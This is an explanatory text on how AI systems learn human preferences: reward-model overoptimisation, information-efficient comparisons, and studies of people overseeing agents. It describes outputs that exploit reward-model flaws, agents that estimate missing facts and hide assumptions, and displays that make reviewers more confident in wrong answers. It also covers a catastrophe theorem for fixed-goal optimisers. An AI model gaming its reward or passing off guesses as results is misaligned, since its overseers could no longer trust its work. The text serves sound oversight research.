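A reward model only approximates what people want. A system that searches hard enough for high-scoring outputs eventually finds some that score well because of the model's mistakes, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two of them each appear 49% of the time and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4, but a flaw in the reward model gives it the highest score.

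Applying best-of-n to this example shows how selection can first help and then harm:

| Drafts | Chance that the flawed output wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

With four drafts, for instance, the flawed output appears with probability 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.08, and all four drafts are the 0.6 output with probability 0.49⁴ ≈ 0.06. The average quality is 0.08 × 0.4 + 0.06 × 0.6 + 0.86 × 0.9 ≈ 0.84. Choosing among a few drafts helps because the reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly. With 100 drafts, the flawed output will probably appear, and the reward model ranks it first whenever it does.

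More labels allow more optimisation, but the allowance grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified case in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution. They prove that optimisation can raise average quality by at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence from the original generator in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. The best of N normally distributed responses is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average.

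With 100,000 comparisons, and assuming that one response in 1,000 is relevant, the labels cover about 200 relevant responses. The logarithm is ln 201 ≈ 5.3 nats, or 7.7 bits, the same shift as picking the best of about 545 drafts. Further optimisation cannot raise the gain above √(2 × 5.3) ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 3.9. Most of the 36,000 bits go into ranking responses to other prompts or ordering responses that will never win.

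The researchers tested the pattern with a large reward model standing in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each small model they recorded the best true gain at any level of selection. With the smallest model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these gains, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The pattern largely held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. (A curve based on log M itself fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.)

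The test involved no human judgments, and Aouad and colleagues name adding them as a next step. But the broader problem is well established. An earlier study by Gao and colleagues found that true quality first rises with the square root of the divergence and later stalls or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in training methods that have no separate reward model and in selection among finished outputs.

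A reward model can't contain more information about its designers' preferences than the data they supplied. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large number of bits of information about their preferences. One condition is that almost all possible outcomes are worth little to people, so skilful pursuit of an unrelated goal destroys most of what they value. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

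The theorem concerns goals that stay fixed and refer only to outcomes, so it doesn't cover a system trained to imitate people's actions. The invented manager can also reject a plan that scores well, which gives her some protection if she notices the fault. A reward model seems safest when it removes weak drafts before a person reads the rest, with a limit on how many drafts it chooses from.

### Choosing better comparisons

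A comparison with a predictable answer carries little information, so a system can learn more from the same number of answers by choosing its questions. One common rule is to pick the question with the largest expected information gain. This is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain, because of the evaluator's errors, even if the system knew what she wanted.

Suppose an assistant is trying to learn what the invented manager cares about most. It currently assigns a probability of 40% to short waits, 30% to staff workload, 20% to cost and 10% to personal contact, which is 1.85 bits of uncertainty. It can show her one of three pairs of plans, and she picks the plan that suits her priority 80% of the time. Her errors have an entropy of 0.722 bits whichever pair she sees.

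| Pair | Chance that the first plan suits her | Chance that she picks it | Entropy of her answer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online booking only, or a phone call to every patient | 90% | 74% | 0.827 | 0.105 |
| Shortest waits, or a plan that favours the other three priorities | 40% | 44% | 0.990 | 0.268 |
| Short waits and personal contact, or low cost and a light workload | 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.278 |

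The third pair is the best choice. If she picks its first plan, the assistant multiplies the probabilities of short waits and personal contact by 0.8 and those of workload and cost by 0.2. That gives 0.32, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives 64% for short waits, 16% for personal contact, 12% for workload and 8% for cost. The uncertainty falls by 0.35 bits to 1.49. Picking the second plan would have reduced it by 0.20 bits, so the average reduction is 0.28 bits, as predicted. The assistant then repeats the calculation with the new probabilities. Now the second pair is best, with an expected reduction of 0.26 bits, compared with 0.18 for showing her the third pair again.

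*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a related method. It estimates how uncertain the reward model is, then pairs a candidate the model currently rates highly with a rival. A setting controls how much the choice of rival favors another strong candidate over the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain.

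The method's first test was a mathematical problem, finding the lowest point of a curved valley from comparisons alone. With five variables, it matched an older method's final error after 20% of its comparison budget, 200 comparisons earlier than the older method. But the older method also chose which comparisons to ask for, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing them well.

The second test, with a small language model, did compare chosen pairs with random ones. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of new preferences correctly when trained on chosen pairs and 56.1% when trained on random pairs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. The chosen-pair figures are the best of five settings, the larger test was run only once, and another AI model, not people, supplied the preferences.

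Other studies report larger savings. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat the results of standard methods with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. Two of its methods favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Clear differences seem to make good examples for training a better language model, which was the study's aim, even though by the rule above these pairs should teach little because their answers are predictable. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) combines an estimate of information gain with a Swiss tournament, in which players usually meet others with similar scores. When labels were scarce, this combination did better than the alternatives tested.

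Results with real people are less encouraging. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), no method did better with chosen questions than with random ones when crowdworkers provided the labels. The paper's main experiments had used artificial evaluators that always preferred the better option. One possible remedy, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a 2026 statistical review, not the textbook of the same title), is to choose who answers each question as well as what to ask.

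Good questions can't make up for inattention. Even the best-chosen comparison can't convey more than 0.28 bits when the person judges with 80% accuracy, or 0.007 bits at 55%. A system that ignores attention can also ask the wrong question. If the differences in the third pair are hard to spot in the text and the invented manager judges it with only 60% accuracy, it conveys 0.03 bits, less than a third of what the first pair conveys. A system that assumed 80% accuracy for every pair would still choose the third, and would draw overconfident conclusions from her answer.

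### Asking about decisions instead of plans

The invented manager could convey much more by answering questions about the 19 open decisions. If each question has four options and takes 30 seconds, her answers would take 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 minutes and carry up to 19 × 2 = 38 bits. That is 4 bits a minute, compared with 0.15 bits a minute for picking one plan from eight. If she gives the right answer only 80% of the time, each answer still carries 2 − 0.72 − 0.2 × 1.58 ≈ 0.96 bits, for a total of about 18 bits, compared with 0.6 bits for a pick that finds the best plan half the time.

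Asking the person a few well-chosen questions may be enough. In the earlier example, the generator got each of 15 decisions right 95% of the time but struggled with the other 4, so the manager needed 680 drafts on average to get an acceptable one. Asking her about those 4 would take two minutes. If she answers correctly and the generator follows her answers, the share of acceptable drafts rises from 0.15% to 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%, and she needs about two drafts on average.

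But someone has to find the right questions first. A system could look for points on which its drafts disagree, but it would overlook the missed-appointment fee that appears in every draft. Whoever writes the questions also limits the possible answers. If the options for missed appointments are a small fee, a large fee, a deposit and a ban on rebooking, the manager's answer still carries up to 2 bits, but she can't ask for a text message instead. An "other" option would help, and so would "no preference", since a forced answer on something she doesn't care about is only noise. Some decisions also depend on each other, so her answers can conflict. She might ask for evening appointments in one answer and no extra staff costs in another.

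*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people miss such decisions. In the first of its three studies, 12 employees of a technology company asked a web-browsing AI agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. Prices also varied by day, and of the three people who saw this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one weekend prices. The participants hadn't mentioned these details because they didn't know the details would matter.

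Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that asking about every small choice would burden users too much, but that systems should make important assumptions visible. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built Pista, a tool that shows an editable list of decisions the user may care about, such as what to do with missing values, before it changes a spreadsheet. The researchers added the list after eight people tried an early version and often didn't know what to question. Nine of the 16 people in the main study used the list, and several said it drew their attention to discrepancies they would otherwise have missed.

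The timing of questions also matters. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) analyse a simple model in which an agent must learn both how the world works and what a person wants, and each question carries a penalty. If the agent asks questions only during a fixed period at the start, there is always some chance that it settles on the wrong action and keeps repeating it. If it asks at regular intervals forever, the total penalty grows in proportion to time. They get better results from a method that weighs the penalty for each question against what the answer would reveal. In the invented clinic, the manager might answer four questions before the generator writes anything, and another when the booking records reveal an unexpected problem.

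### Writing and editing

Writing lets the manager raise a topic that nobody asked about. At 40 words a minute, she types about 4 characters, or 4 bits of text, per second.

Only part of the information in typed text is preference. Suppose the invented manager types "If someone misses an appointment, send a text message". Those nine words contain 54 bits of text but only 2 bits of preference, because they settle one decision among four options. Even so, settling all 19 open decisions this way would take only 171 words, or a little over four minutes of typing, once she has thought of them all and made up her mind.

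Pista's users could correct a single step without explaining which part of the work they meant or restating the whole task. Their messages averaged 12.9 words, compared with 27.6 with an ordinary agent. At 40 words a minute, that is 19 seconds of typing instead of 41. They completed about the same share of the work either way, so the longer messages don't seem to have conveyed more of what mattered.

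The system also has to interpret feedback correctly. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, gave 13 people at a research lab plans that could contain errors, drawn as diagrams of linked steps. Participants could edit the steps directly or write feedback for a language model to use in revising the plan. One version of the system also let them write feedback about selected steps or have the model merge and split steps.

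Participants usually combined these methods, writing feedback for broad changes and then fixing details by hand. Of their 178 written messages, 169 told the model what to change, and only 9 described a problem and left the solution to the model. They found direct edits precise but laborious. They found it easier to have the model rewrite the whole plan from a message, but saw a risk that it would break parts that already worked. The additional tools saved some effort, but the final plans were slightly better without them. Participants also checked less carefully as they tired.

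In a separate test, He and colleagues measured how well models carry out such feedback. They damaged working plans for school maths problems, then gave a model a written description of the repair. When the model rewrote the whole plan, the new plan gave the correct answer 84% of the time. When it saw and rewrote only the selected steps, the rest of the plan stayed intact, but the success rate fell to 55%. Showing it the rest of the plan as context raised the rate to 66%. Even a clear and correct instruction can therefore fail, so the evaluator should read the revised plan before she approves it.

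The generator doesn't have to interpret a direct edit, but people can still make mistakes when editing, as the *Plan-Then-Execute* study found. An edit also gives the generator no definite information about the parts a person leaves alone. If the hypothetical manager rewrites one rule and leaves the other 24 decisions unchanged, she may agree with them or may never have noticed them.

### Helping people review

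Better displays could help people notice more. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's work: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who missed errors often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

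The researchers then combined the list with links to the relevant screenshots and steps in the agent's record. In the third study, 12 new participants judged eight answers each, four with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
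| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People were faster and more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. The percentages amount to 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48 in each condition, and the study is too small to rule out a real improvement. The averages in the paper also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers. People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The researchers suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed, since the display showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded success.

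Reviewing plans in advance may prevent some problems. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, these strategies did much less to help people correct it. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgment.

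Pista goes further by involving people throughout the work. It pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps, explains what it did, and lets the user ask questions, correct the step or try an alternative. Sabouri and colleagues had 16 people do one spreadsheet task with Pista and another with an agent that did everything at once.

| Result | Pista | Ordinary agent |
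|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Coded points in people's explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People explained the agent's work in significantly more detail after using Pista, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. The differences in completed work and problems found were small for a study of this size. Greater trust also made one participant feel less need to check thoroughly. Taking part in the work seems to improve people's understanding more reliably than it improves the outcome.

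People can also check work actively and still miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with coding agents on tasks in which the researchers had planted a fault. Many inspected the code, ran tests and sent follow-up requests without checking the assumption that correctness depended on. One assumed the solution was correct because the available tests had passed, and some produced output that revealed a fault but misread it. To catch the fault, people had to work out what could fail, find a test that would expose it and interpret the result correctly. In the invented clinic, a tick beside "missed appointments handled" would do little to help the manager do this, whereas the question "Should patients pay a fee when they miss an appointment?" would show her what she had to decide.
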